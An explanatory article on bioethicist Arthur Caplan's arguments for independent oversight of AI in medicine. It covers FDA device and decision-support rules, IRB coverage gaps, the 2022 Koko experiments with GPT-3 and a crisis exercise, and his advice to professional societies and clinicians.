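# Arthur Caplan's calls for regulatory oversight of AI in medicine

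## Arthur Caplan and the bodies that oversee medical AI

Arthur Caplan (born 1950) is an American bioethicist who has argued since early 2023 that AI tools are reaching patients before anyone independent has checked them. Most of his career has had little to do with computers. He took a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science at Columbia University, then worked at the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, and led bioethics centers at the universities of Minnesota and Pennsylvania. He helped create the US system for distributing donor organs and advised on the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984. At Pennsylvania he was involved in the gene therapy trial in which a volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died. The family sued, making Caplan the first bioethicist to be sued over his professional role. The case against him did not proceed, and the university settled. In 2012 he moved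 to New York University (NYU), where he founded the medical school's Division of Medical Ethics. Recent biographical accounts call him professor emeritus, but the undated author's note under his *Bad Facts Make Bad Policies in Reproductive Health, Says Ethicist* still lists him as the division's director.

That commentary first ran on Medscape, a news site for doctors, and many of Caplan's views on AI reached the profession through his regular pieces there. The notes under them disclose that he is a contributing author and adviser for Medscape and holds an unpaid position on Johnson & Johnson's panel for compassionate use, the practice of giving seriously ill patients an unapproved drug outside a clinical trial. Johnson & Johnson was the first drug company to seek formal advice from outside ethicists on such requests, according to Fortune's *J&J brings in ethicists to judge on requests for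 experimental drugs* (2015). The company can reject the panel's advice, but Caplan said it must "give us a rationale if they disagree". Caplan (2022), in *Electronic Long Form (ELF) Disclosure of Arthur Caplan, PhD*, added that NYU receives administrative funding for the panel from Janssen, the company's drug arm. In the 2021 version, he also reported a paid seat on an advisory board at WIRB/WCG, a firm that sells ethics review of research. That tie bears on his AI views more directly than the others, since wider ethics review would mean more business for such firms.

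No single American body approves clinical AI, meaning software that uses AI to help diagnose, treat, advise or monitor patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority over products, research review boards over studies, professional societies over their members, and state medical boards over doctors' licenses, so a tool can go without oversight from any of them.

### How software becomes a medical device

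The FDA's authority over software depends on what the software is intended to do. US law defines a medical device as a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and software can qualify. A program not intended for those purposes is not a medical device, even if it contains extensive medical information.

The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, defines that intent in *Meaning of intended uses* as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labeling. Regulators can infer it from advertising, what company representatives say or write, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. They can also consider a company's knowledge that people use its product for a purpose it never advertised. If the FDA has already authorized a device or exempted it from premarket notification, however, the company's knowledge that doctors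 use it in an unapproved way does not prove intent by itself. As written, this exception does not cover companies whose products have never been devices, which is the position of most chatbot developers.

A product that counts as a medical device must normally pass premarket review before it can be sold, unless the FDA has exempted that type of device. The common route is 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial.

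### The exemption for clinical decision support

Congress narrowed the FDA's reach in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The Act took several kinds of software out of the device definition, among them billing systems, electronic records and wellness apps unrelated to disease. It also took out some clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians recommendations about a patient. To escape, decision support software must meet all of these conditions:

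- It does not acquire or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern from a sensor such as a heart monitor.
- It works with medical information about the patient, or with general medical information such as practice guidelines.
- It offers recommendations to a health care professional.
- It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

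Under the statute, available in full on govinfo (the government's publishing service), the health secretary can bring exempt software back under device law after finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. For each kind of software, the secretary has to publish the finding with its evidence, take public comment for at least 30 days and then issue a final order.

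The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions. It is a guidance document, so it states the agency's current thinking and is not binding. The FDA published one version on January 6, 2026 and replaced it on January 29 with the text that Innolitics transcribes in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) found it unusual that the agency had made changes of this size without asking for public comment. They quote Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, as saying that the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

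The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA held that a program had to offer more than one to avoid device rules. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the law firm Cooley's analysis of the January 6 version, calls the reversal a significant departure and also notes a softer line on risk scores, such as a patient's chance of a future heart attack. In the January 29 text, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This "enforcement discretion" is weaker than an exemption, because Congress wrote the exemption, whereas the FDA can withdraw its discretion by revising the guidance again.

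Device law still covers urgent uses, such as a program that scans records for signs of stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm, because a clinician has no time to examine the program's reasoning. The FDA's underlying concern is automation bias, the tendency of people to over-rely on automated suggestions, either by following bad advice or by failing to act when no prompt comes. Cooley objects that the FDA supports this concern with one 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The objection weakens the FDA's citation more than the concern itself, since Cooley offers no evidence that today's doctors resist automated advice any better.

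The condition about independent review is the hardest for modern AI to meet. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, what data they relied on and how it performed in clinical studies, and that the software flag missing or unexpected inputs. One example in the guidance is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. Although the use is not urgent and a trained professional reads the output, the FDA classes the program as a device because the developer has not adequately disclosed which inputs it uses, how the training and validation data differ, or which variables led to a given recommendation.

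### Generative AI at the FDA

Reports conflict on whether the FDA has authorized any generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. In September 2026 MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. But Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) says the FDA cleared UpDoc, prescription software that helps adults manage insulin, on December 23, 2025. The company announced the clearance only in June 2026 and said the product talks with patients using large language models, which are programs trained on text to produce text.

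The details partly reconcile the two. According to the law firm Steptoe, the language model in UpDoc handles only the conversation. A fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan that the patient's own doctor defines, and the FDA cleared the app in the same category as drug dose calculators. Going by the company's description, the agency has therefore cleared a product that contains a language model, which is very different from clearing a model that diagnoses patients or chooses their treatment. Steptoe also counts more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices with FDA authorization, none of them for mental health.

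An FDA pilot program called TEMPO allows Limbic to sell Unpacked, a generative AI product, without authorization. As Innolitics describes the pilot, the company collects much of its evidence after launch and later uses it to apply for authorization.

General rules for generative AI do not exist yet. On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The agency wrote in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper proposes no policy change and leaves open whether the approaches under discussion would need new legal powers. The comment period closed on October 19. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and manufacturers submitted hundreds of comments.

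### When research rules apply

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. It has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution. The board weighs risks against expected benefits and checks the plan for informed consent. It can demand changes, refuse approval or halt a study.

Two sets of federal rules require IRB review of studies. The Common Rule, which about twenty departments and agencies have adopted, covers research that the government conducts or funds. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and it applies when researchers interact with living people or use their identifiable private information. Some low-risk work, such as many surveys, is exempt. The FDA's rules cover clinical investigations of drugs and devices,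 whoever pays for them. The Cures Act loosened these rules for devices by removing the word "local" from the description of the review committee, which allowed central and commercial boards. Universities and hospitals often go beyond both sets of rules and require IRB review for all their research on people.

A private company testing its own product can fall outside all of this oversight. If it takes no federal money, the Common Rule does not apply, and if the product is not a device, neither do the FDA's research rules. The company can also describe the test as product improvement, with no aim of adding to general knowledge. The best-known case before the current wave of AI involved Facebook. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported altering the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether moods spread.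 The journal's editor later noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. The same issue arose in 2023 with Koko, an online mental health service that tried out AI-written replies on its users.

Software that falls outside the device definition therefore avoids the FDA's premarket review, and a privately funded test of it is not covered by the federal rule that would most likely have required IRB review. A few states fill part of the gap. Maryland, for example, applies the federal standards to all research on people, whoever funds it.

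### Professional societies and state boards

Professional societies, such as those of psychiatrists or radiologists, write practice guidelines and codes of ethics, and can discipline or expel members who break the code. They have no authority over software companies, and a doctor can usually practice without belonging to one. Their standards have indirect influence when courts use them to judge whether a doctor was negligent, or when hospitals and insurers use them to decide what to buy and cover.

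A society that tried to go further could run into antitrust law. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, federal courts found that the association had organized an unlawful boycott of chiropractors, partly through an ethics rule against working with them. An agreement among doctors to shun a company's product would invite a similar challenge, although a society may publish its honest judgment that the product is unsafe. Societies gain binding authority mainly when government grants it. Mammography clinics, for instance, need accreditation from an FDA-approved body, such as the American College of Radiology. On generative AI, the American Medical Association has so far asked the FDA for risk-based oversight.

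State medical boards license doctors and can suspend or revoke a license for negligent care, whatever tools the doctor used.

### A chatbot in the consulting room

Suppose a family doctor sees a patient with fatigue, joint pain and a rash across the cheeks. The doctor enters the symptoms, vital signs and lab results into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the likely diagnoses. The chatbot returns a ranked list with lupus at the top.

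If the developer sells the chatbot as a general-purpose assistant and tells users not to rely on it for diagnosis, its labels and advertising point away from a medical purpose, and the FDA has not treated it as a device. The developer surely knows what doctors do with it, and the intended-use regulation would let the FDA weigh that knowledge, so the chatbot avoids regulation partly because the agency has held back. In January, McCarty (2026) observed in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* that generative AI had largely avoided FDA oversight, but he thought professional use of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had unveiled two days earlier, could change that.

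If the developer marketed the same chatbot to doctors as a diagnostic aid, it would be a device unless the decision support exemption covered it. The chatbot meets many of the exemption's conditions. The doctor typed in text and numbers, the case is not urgent, and the FDA's guidance gives the example of a program that turns symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values into a list of possible diagnoses for a professional to review. If the doctor added a photograph of the rash, the exemption would not apply, because the chatbot would be analyzing a medical image. The condition that the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice is harder to meet. The chatbot can cite guidelines and write out a rationale, but the doctor cannot tell whether that rationale reflects how the model arrived at lupus, and a general-purpose model seldom comes with validation results for patients like this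 one. By the reasoning of the mammography example, it would be a device. A more lenient official might accept the cited guidelines as a sufficient basis, and the FDA has not settled the point for chatbots. If the developer had aimed the chatbot at patients, the exemption would not be available, since it covers only advice to professionals, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk patient software.

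No IRB reviews the consultation either, because treating a patient is not research. If the developer later studies such conversations to improve its model, that work also goes without IRB review, because the developer is a private company and its product has not been classed as a device. If the doctor's hospital ran a study comparing diagnoses made with and without the chatbot, an IRB would review the study but not the chatbot's everyday use.

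The doctor's professional society can publish advice on chatbots, but the doctor may not read it. That leaves the state medical board, which has jurisdiction over the doctor but cannot make the developer change the chatbot. If the diagnosis is wrong and the patient is harmed, the board can ask why the doctor trusted the list, but it will probably hear of the case only if someone complains.

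## Independent review of experiments on patients: the Koko cases

Koko is a free online service where users, most of them young, give one another mental health support by text without a clinician's oversight. In 2022 it ran two experiments that press coverage has often treated as one. In August and September, it tested a short scripted exercise on people who seemed at risk of harming themselves. In October, it let users draft replies to one another with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. The GPT-3 test became public in January 2023, and the trial of the scripted exercise drew wide attention that March. Caplan condemned both experiments, and his argument for independent review of AI tools starts with them.

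### Replies drafted by GPT-3

Koko users who wanted to answer someone's post could ask "Koko Bot" to write a reply, which they could then edit, send or reject. About 4,000 people received such messages. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reported that there were 30,000 messages and that Koko withdrew the feature after a few days because it "felt kind of sterile".

Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, described the test on Twitter on January 6, 2023. He wrote that recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than messages people wrote alone, and that response times had halved, to well under a minute. But he added that the approach failed once "people learned" that a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived its users. Edwards also reported, in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*,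 that Koko had not informed the 4,000 people beforehand.

In an email to Insider, quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Furor over use of ChatGPT in mental healthcare* (2023), Caplan called using AI without informing users "grossly unethical". He wrote that the intervention was not standard care and that no psychiatric or psychological group had verified that it worked. He wanted a research ethics committee or IRB to closely review any experiment on people with mental illness before, during and after it. In *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, however, he said it was unclear whether users had known and consented, adding, "If not, this was highly unethical." He also asked for privacy protection, a notice that the technology was experimental, and an independent committee to make sure that users saw a conflict of interest statement.

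Morris told Gizmodo that the "people" in the tweet were himself and his team, and that users had known about the feature all along. Koko explained it when they signed up, and each AI-assisted message carried a note that its sender had written it "in collaboration with Koko Bot". He called the feature opt-in. He told Insider that it had imposed no further risk, involved no deception and collected no names, email addresses or other identifying details. He also argued that Koko did not need separate consent because everyone agrees to its terms before using the service, and that a similar university study would have counted as "exempt" research.

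If the messages carried that label, the charge of outright concealment is wrong, and Caplan's harshest verdict, which depended on it, does not apply. It is less clear who opted in. Morris told Insider that Koko had offered GPT-3 to its "peer supporters", which suggests that the person writing the reply made the choice. The person in distress who received it could see the label but may have had no way to decline in advance.

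The claim about exemption is weak. The closest federal exemption covers harmless, brief behavioral interventions, and applies only to adults who agree beforehand to take part. Koko did not record ages during an earlier study, but a separate 2017 survey of its users found a mean age of about 18, so many were probably minors. At a university, someone other than the researcher would also normally decide whether a study was exempt. Morris was more open on this point with Gizmodo, calling it "an important question" whether such work outside academia should go through IRBs.

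### A one-minute exercise for people in crisis

In the crisis trial, which did not use generative AI, Koko's software searched platforms such as Discord, Tumblr, Telegram and Facebook Messenger for more than a thousand keywords, including "depression" and "sewer-slide", a coded spelling of suicide. When users aged 18 to 25 posted these keywords, the software sent them to a chatbot, which showed them a privacy policy and terms of service stating that Koko could use their data for research. The chatbot then asked what they were struggling with. If the answer indicated risk, Koko randomly assigned the person to either receive a crisis hotline number or complete a one-minute "enhanced" exercise.

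The exercise was a scripted online form. Users answered questions about what had upset them, what might help them cope and whom they could talk to, with cat pictures between the questions. The form ended with a safety plan they could save as a screenshot. The last page also included instructions for reaching a hotline, so users who reached the end still received the usual referral.

*Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial in the *Journal of Behavioral and Cognitive Therapy*. Morris is one of its four authors. According to the preprint, 374 people took part. Ten minutes later, those who had done the exercise reported a larger drop in hopelessness than those given only the hotline number, and were more than twice as likely to report using the resources Koko had given them.

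These results are encouraging, but feeling less hopeless after ten minutes is weak evidence of whether someone will attempt suicide the next week. The two groups had also received different resources, so the usage figure does not show that more people called a hotline. Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute objected that the design did nothing to protect people the exercise made feel worse. When reporters asked about longer follow-up, Morris said that Koko had done some and that the status quo involved none.

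*“Just awful” experiment points suicidal teens at chatbot* (Malwarebytes, 2023) quotes Caplan in its headline. He said that trying "unproven interventions on potentially suicidal persons" was "completely, horribly unethical", and that he had not in recent years seen a study "so callously asleep at the ethical wheel".

There was already some evidence for exercises of this type. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, Morris and Schleider, 2022) compared users' answers before and after three Koko courses of five to eight minutes. That design cannot show whether users would have felt better anyway, and the courses were longer than the exercise in the crisis trial. The exercise was therefore "unproven", but so is every treatment that justifies a randomized trial. Koko could have given it to all its users without a comparison, and nobody would have learned whether it helped.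 Caplan's objection is stronger as a complaint that no independent person had judged the risk beforehand.

The hotline number was not a proven alternative either, and Morris had reason to say that a phone number alone was not enough. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) report in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* that about 3,800 people a month take an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch helpline's website. About 70% score high, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

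### Consent at the moment of crisis

Morris defended the lack of a separate consent form by saying that asking people to consent at that moment would "churn out a ton of people" and block their access to help. He added that IRBs often excuse researchers from obtaining consent, especially in internet research. He declined to say whether the participants had meaningfully consented. Asked whether the experiment had been transparent to them, he said he needed more time to think about it.

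He was right that consent is not an absolute requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), an IRB can waive it if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare, and the research is not practicable without it. The prospect of losing most participants is relevant to practicability but not to risk, which was the contested point with suicidal users. The waiver also has to come from a board, but here the founder of the service being tested made the decision.

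An earlier Koko trial also suggests that Koko could have asked for consent without denying anyone access to help. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, studied users whom Koko's software had flagged as being in crisis in 2017. Koko showed all of them a list of crisis services before treating the two groups differently. In 2022, Koko could likewise have given everyone the hotline number first and then asked whether they would join a study. Some would still have left, and those who stayed might not have been typical, but everyone would have had the number.

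Caplan's demand for review is therefore better supported than his demand for consent. In his Medscape commentary at the time, he said the level of consent for someone with suicidal thoughts should be "extremely high". A review board applying the federal criteria could have disagreed and approved the trial much as Koko ran it, perhaps with longer follow-up and a plan for people who got worse.

### What Stony Brook's IRB decided

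Jessica Schleider, a co-author of the paper on the crisis trial and then an assistant professor of psychology at Stony Brook University, said that her team had submitted the project to the university's IRB, which determined that it was "not human subjects research". She explained that no recruitment or data collection had taken place at Stony Brook, that Koko's staff had settled the design, and that her lab had "strictly analyzed the de-identified data" from an evaluation Koko had already planned.

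On that account, the ruling follows from the text of the Common Rule, because the Stony Brook team neither interacted with the participants nor used private information from which their identity "may readily be ascertained". Perakslis objected that Koko had collected demographic details that could identify people. Users had given their age, gender identity and sexual identity, but those three details are seldom enough to identify one person among the users of several large platforms. Privacy was also a smaller problem than the risk that the exercise would make someone more desperate, which removing names from the data does nothing to address.

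The board thus ruled only on the analysis, and no board examined the exercise, the random assignment or the ten-minute follow-up. HHS, the federal health department, acknowledges a gap in oversight of privately funded company research, which included Koko's part.

Koko's 2017 trial had divided the work in the same way. The company randomized 39,450 new users as part of what Jaroszewski and colleagues, in their paper on the trial, called "ongoing quality improvement efforts". Its software flagged 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis, and half of these were in the group eligible for extra messages meant to correct common fears about crisis services, such as that a call brings the police. Harvard's IRB approved the analysis of "preexisting, anonymous data", and Cornell's had ruled in much the same way on the Facebook mood study of 2014. Among the 41% who answered the follow-up, 49% of the treatment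 group had used a crisis service, compared with 40% of the control group. People who did not answer were slightly more likely to have been at high risk. This difference could have been chance, but a safety reviewer would want to investigate it. Jaroszewski and colleagues asked how much apps should tell users about such experiments, but left the question open.

Caplan also criticized the GPT-3 test for undisclosed conflicts of interest. That criticism applies only partly to the crisis trial. Schleider had co-founded a company that helps organizations use single-session exercises, and the preprint listed this as a conflict. She said the company had not promoted the exercise in the trial. Readers of the preprint could take that interest into account, but the disclosure came too late for participants to do so.

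### A rule that would have covered Koko

Ghose, in *An Overhaul for Human Research*, describes an older federal proposal to apply the Common Rule to every study at an institution that receives government money, even if a drug company paid for the study. The government left this out of the revised rule it issued in 2017. The proposal would have covered Stony Brook, but it would not have been enough to require independent review of the Koko experiment, because Koko conducted the experiment and Stony Brook only analyzed de-identified data.

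Two other rules would have covered the crisis trial. One would extend Maryland's law on privately funded research nationwide. The other would bar university researchers from analyzing data from a planned experiment on people unless an IRB had reviewed the experiment itself. Universities could adopt this second rule on their own, and journals could enforce it by refusing papers without such a review. It would also have covered the 2017 trial, but not the GPT-3 test, in which no university took part. It might also lead companies to stop sharing their results. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told Gizmodo that failed experiments in the industry already tend to go unpublished.

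A nationwide version of Maryland's law would cover the GPT-3 test only if it counted as research, and Morris called it "just a product feature explored". In the month that Koko ran the test, the federal advisory committee SACHRP had addressed a similar argument, that validating an algorithm is not research because it adds nothing to general knowledge. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), the committee accepted this only where developers will never use the algorithm beyond the original data. If they are building a tool for a wider population, it argued, the work resembles the development of a diagnostic test and should get the same oversight. The advice was not binding, and it concerned AI built from people's data more than live trials of a chatbot. But the reasoning also applies to a feature that Koko might have offered to every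 user.

The FDA's research rules would have required IRB review if either product had been a medical device under investigation. The agency was unlikely to apply those rules to the exercise, since it generally doesn't enforce device rules against apps that teach coping skills.

### Caplan's account of March 2023

*Can Artificial Intelligence Chat Bots Help Prevent Suicide?* (Caplan, 2023), a Medscape commentary, appears to blend the two experiments. It describes a platform called "Coco" that worked with Discord to test an AI chatbot that counseled suicidal people. In Caplan's account, one group interacted with the experimental program and another received "the standard human response, as I understand it". The random assignment and the suicidal users come from the crisis trial, and the AI-written counseling seems to come from the GPT-3 test. No one in either experiment talked to GPT-3 directly,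 and the comparison group in the crisis trial received a phone number.

The mistake weakens one of his objections. Caplan warned against handing people over to a program when they do not understand that there is no human "at the other end". The warning partly applies to the crisis trial, where a chatbot asked people what they were struggling with. Reporters who later opened Koko's chatbot through Giphy, a gallery of animated images, saw no notice that it was a bot. But the chatbot screened users, and the exercise was a form with fixed questions. In the GPT-3 test, a human sent every message, and according to Morris, the label disclosed the AI's role.

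His complaint about missing review does not depend on the technology, since the Common Rule applies equally to a language model and a questionnaire. The omission is harder to excuse for the scripted exercise, because a board could have read all of it in an afternoon. With GPT-3, a board would have had to judge samples of the output and decide how far to trust untrained volunteers to catch a harmful draft.

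What the crisis trial cannot supply is evidence about the dangers of generative AI.

### Research rules since 2023

The federal rules that left Koko's experiments unreviewed have not changed. The Congressional Research Service's April 2026 overview still describes the version that took effect in 2019 and lists as an open question whether the protections are sufficient when researchers reuse identifiable information to develop AI. The FDA's September 2022 proposal to align its research rules with the Common Rule was still not final.

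The bodies that might have updated the rules have shrunk or been shut down. SACHRP had warned that much AI research was "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective", and had said that a fresh look at what makes data identifiable was overdue. HHS terminated the committee as of March 31, 2025. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the office that oversees IRBs is down to about 10 employees, compared with roughly 40 when fully staffed.

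HHS has put a revision of the Common Rule on its regulatory agenda that may loosen review. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew-language *Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Human Research*, reports that the revision would widen the exemptions for some low-risk studies, ease the handling of trivial changes to a protocol and clarify the term "undue influence". The department acknowledges that some studies would receive less oversight, but it has not published the wording, so it is not yet clear which. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, criticizes the department for calling the current framework out of date and then proposing lighter rules instead of protections suited to AI.

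However, the National Institutes of Health released a draft policy on November 2, 2026, that would extend safety monitoring from clinical trials to all the clinical research the agency supports, according to a summary in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*. The policy would not affect a company testing its own product with its own money.

Such tests could now reach far more people. OpenAI has said that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is more than 1.35 million people, based on 900 million users, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). If OpenAI paid for a comparison of two ways of answering these users, and the FDA did not treat ChatGPT as a device, no federal rule would require an IRB to review the study.

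## What Caplan asks of professional societies, lawmakers and doctors

In the March 2023 commentary that blended the two Koko experiments, Caplan also described what medicine would need before AI programs could look after patients. He suspected that AI had a future in providing care, and he expected some programs to start talking with patients and, "at least initially, guide their care". He did not want to exclude such programs permanently, but he thought medicine still lacked the "ethical infrastructure" for them.

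### Vetting by people with nothing to sell

Caplan used "infrastructure" to mean conditions that should be met before a program goes into use. Professional societies with relevant expertise would vet the program, and everyone who used it would know it was a machine. Its operator would protect conversations from hackers and would not resell information about users to drug companies or anyone else. Medicine would also need clear standards for disclosure and consent, and settled rules on who is liable when a program fails a patient.

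The vetting requirement is the most important part of the argument. A person in distress cannot judge whether a chatbot's advice is sound. The company that built the chatbot knows more but has a financial interest in concluding that it is ready. So does a health service that wants to buy it, because, as Caplan pointed out, answering a mental health inquiry with AI may cost less than paying a person. That leaves the vetting to people who know the field and gain nothing from the sale.

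Caplan (2024) explained this kind of distrust more fully when he criticized preauthorization, the rule that a health insurer must approve a treatment before the patient can have it. He said insurers have a conflict of interest because "they don't want to spend money", and no neutral third party reviews whether the treatment is appropriate. He cited a doctor who had reviewed requests for Cigna and told ProPublica that the company's message was, in effect, "deny, deny, deny". When he learned that some insurers were considering letting AI review the requests, he called the idea "ethically nuts", since the software would add a decision-maker with no accountability or transparency. His objection to chatbot companies is the same, although they profit from saying yes rather than no, because they too have money at stake when they judge the evidence.

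The same objection applies to the societies. Psychiatrists who vet a mental health chatbot are judging a cheaper competitor to their own services, and a profession can try to shut out its competitors, as the medical profession did when it boycotted chiropractors. Caplan has not addressed this problem in his comments on AI. The societies could reduce it by including people from outside the profession, as Johnson & Johnson's compassionate use panel does with patient advocates. They could also publish their test cases and results, so that others could check rejections as well as approvals.

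Caplan also described the test only loosely. He wanted a society to be able to say that a program offers "reasonable responses, reasonable advice, and reasonable support". A psychiatric society could do that by having its members grade a sample of the program's replies. The grades would show what experts think of the replies, but finding out whether patients get better would take a trial. Caplan did not say whether societies should insist on a trial, who would pay for the vetting, or how often a society should repeat the vetting after the company changes the program.

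### A test of AI summaries

Later in 2023, Caplan was much more welcoming toward a different use of AI. The Hastings Center's *AI Meets Bioethics Literature*, which he wrote with Lee Igel, a clinical professor at NYU, describes a "small, non-scientific experiment" in explaining research to the public. They gave ten journal articles by members of Caplan's division to Sighteer, an Israeli startup that generates content with AI. Sighteer's staff had its platform summarize each article, explain the ethical issues simply, and write posts of about 100 words for Twitter and LinkedIn, with pictures. This took about a minute. Caplan and Igel checked the results for accuracy and interest, had the AI redo those that fell short, and added a watermark disclosing that AI had made them.

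They judged the published samples "succinct, readable, and accurate". They did not report how many attempts they had rejected or compare the summaries with anything else. Sighteer had also suggested the test and operated the platform, so the arrangement was similar to the company-run testing Caplan had warned about that March.

One sample summarized a paper Caplan co-wrote on transplanting pig organs into people. The first reader to comment asked why the chatbot thought religious leaders had to be "on board" before the transplants could go ahead. Someone conceded in reply that the paper had raised religious concerns without giving any religion a veto, and that the paper itself was "muddy" on the difference. One of the paper's own authors had therefore approved a summary with a distortion that an outsider noticed at once. The harm here was trivial, but the case is a fair example of why Caplan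 wants someone other than the people involved to do the checking.

BioEdge contrasted the essay's optimism with a test by another academic, Merz, who asked ChatGPT for a short essay with references. ChatGPT described the ethical issues adequately but listed four papers that did not exist. When Merz queried one of them, it changed the reference five times, and every version was wrong. The two results are compatible because Sighteer's platform had access to the article, whereas ChatGPT had to produce its references from its training.

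Caplan and Igel also asked whether it is irresponsible to ignore generative AI now that it can do impressive work, even if people have to oversee and revise the output. They mentioned the time it could save professionals and the duty of experts to share what they know, but did not answer the question outright. Another commenter replied that they had overstated the technology's potential and played down its hazards.

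The question is more consistent with the March commentary than it first appears. A person can correct a social media post before anyone sees it, and a bad one does little damage, whereas a chatbot's reply to someone who is suicidal arrives before anyone has checked it. But the question also raises some doubt about Caplan's demand for vetting, because if a chatbot would help people who cannot find a therapist, they go without that help for as long as a society's review takes. Caplan set no deadline for the societies and did not say what should happen if they never start.

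### The chatbot as a second opinion

Doctors began using chatbots before the infrastructure was in place. In *Work Clinically and Ethically With Chatbots and AI*, Caplan cited a survey in which 70% of responding physicians said they used chatbots to help with clinical decisions. He was answering doctors who had asked him how to use chatbots properly with patients, rather than for scheduling or handling data. The commentary first ran on Medscape in 2025, according to the code in its web address, and a blog reposted it on January 7, 2026.

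Caplan was still not sure that chatbots were ready for clinical use. He thought a chatbot could at best serve as a "curbside consult", the informal opinion a doctor gets from a colleague in the corridor. It could remind a doctor of something overlooked in a diagnosis, but it could not make the final decision. His reason was that the best medical databases are often proprietary or behind paywalls, so chatbots repeat whatever circulates on the internet, true or not. He gave no error rates, and the point about paywalls would not apply to a company that had licensed that material.

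Caplan said doctors should obtain the patient's informed consent and be open about how they will use the chatbot. He also said they should make sure any personal information they enter stays private, since many chatbot companies never designed their products for clinical use. He warned that doctors, not the company, are responsible for the diagnosis and the treatment they recommend.

The comparison with a colleague supports the warning about responsibility, because a doctor who follows a colleague's bad informal advice is still responsible for the result. It gives less support for requiring consent, because doctors seldom ask a patient's permission before consulting a colleague, particularly if they leave out the patient's name. Caplan therefore holds the chatbot to a stricter standard than the colleague. The best justification is that the doctor knows the colleague's training and can count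 on professional confidentiality, and neither is true of a chatbot.

Consent also protects the patient less if nobody has tested the tool, because the doctor cannot say how often the chatbot is wrong about similar cases. Caplan made a similar point about psychiatric drugs in a 2024 commentary, *Medication Overuse in Mental Health Facilities*. California had responded to the overuse of sedating drugs by requiring consent from the patient or a relative. Caplan supported consent but denied that it could solve "an infrastructure problem", which in that case was a shortage of staff and safe buildings. By the same reasoning, a patient's consent cannot make up for the lack of any review of a chatbot. Yet in the 2025 commentary Caplan does not call for professional societies to vet anything. He may only have meant to give practical advice to doctors who were already using these tools, but this left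 the individual doctor as the only safeguard.

Caplan has asked for less with AI products that do not treat anyone. In 2024, he discussed "death bots", which use recordings, diaries and other material to imitate a dead person for the family. He did not oppose them, but he wanted buyers to understand, when they consent, that the bot may say things the person never would have said. He also wanted to know who controls the data and who can shut the bot down.

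### Standards before the law arrives

Caplan returned to the professional bodies in June 2026, in an interview for doctors who run hospitals and health systems. In Caplan and Sacopulos (2026), *Ethics at the Edge*, he named AI first among four ethical challenges of the coming decade and listed questions that legislation and regulation had not yet addressed:

- At what point does a doctor have to disclose the use of AI to the patient?
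- How good must an AI system be before it takes over a given job?
- Who is liable if AI plays a part in a medical mistake?
- What protects the privacy of health data?

Caplan told the leaders to work with their professional associations "to set standards now". This request is more modest than his 2023 call for vetting, which would mean testing each program. An association can write a standard on disclosure without examining any products. The request is also more realistic, because the associations have no authority over software companies.

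In 2025 Caplan told doctors flatly that they were responsible and the company was not. That advice fits poorly with the interview, in which he treated liability as an open question. It is sensible as a warning, because a patient who suffers harm can sue the doctor whatever the chatbot's role, but whether the company should share the cost is a separate question.

Caplan said that privacy regulations like HIPAA, the main US law on health information, dated from before the internet existed. The internet already existed when Congress passed HIPAA in 1996, but the law does have the gap he had in mind. It covers health care providers, insurers and the firms that handle data for them, and usually doesn't cover companies that offer chatbots directly to the public.

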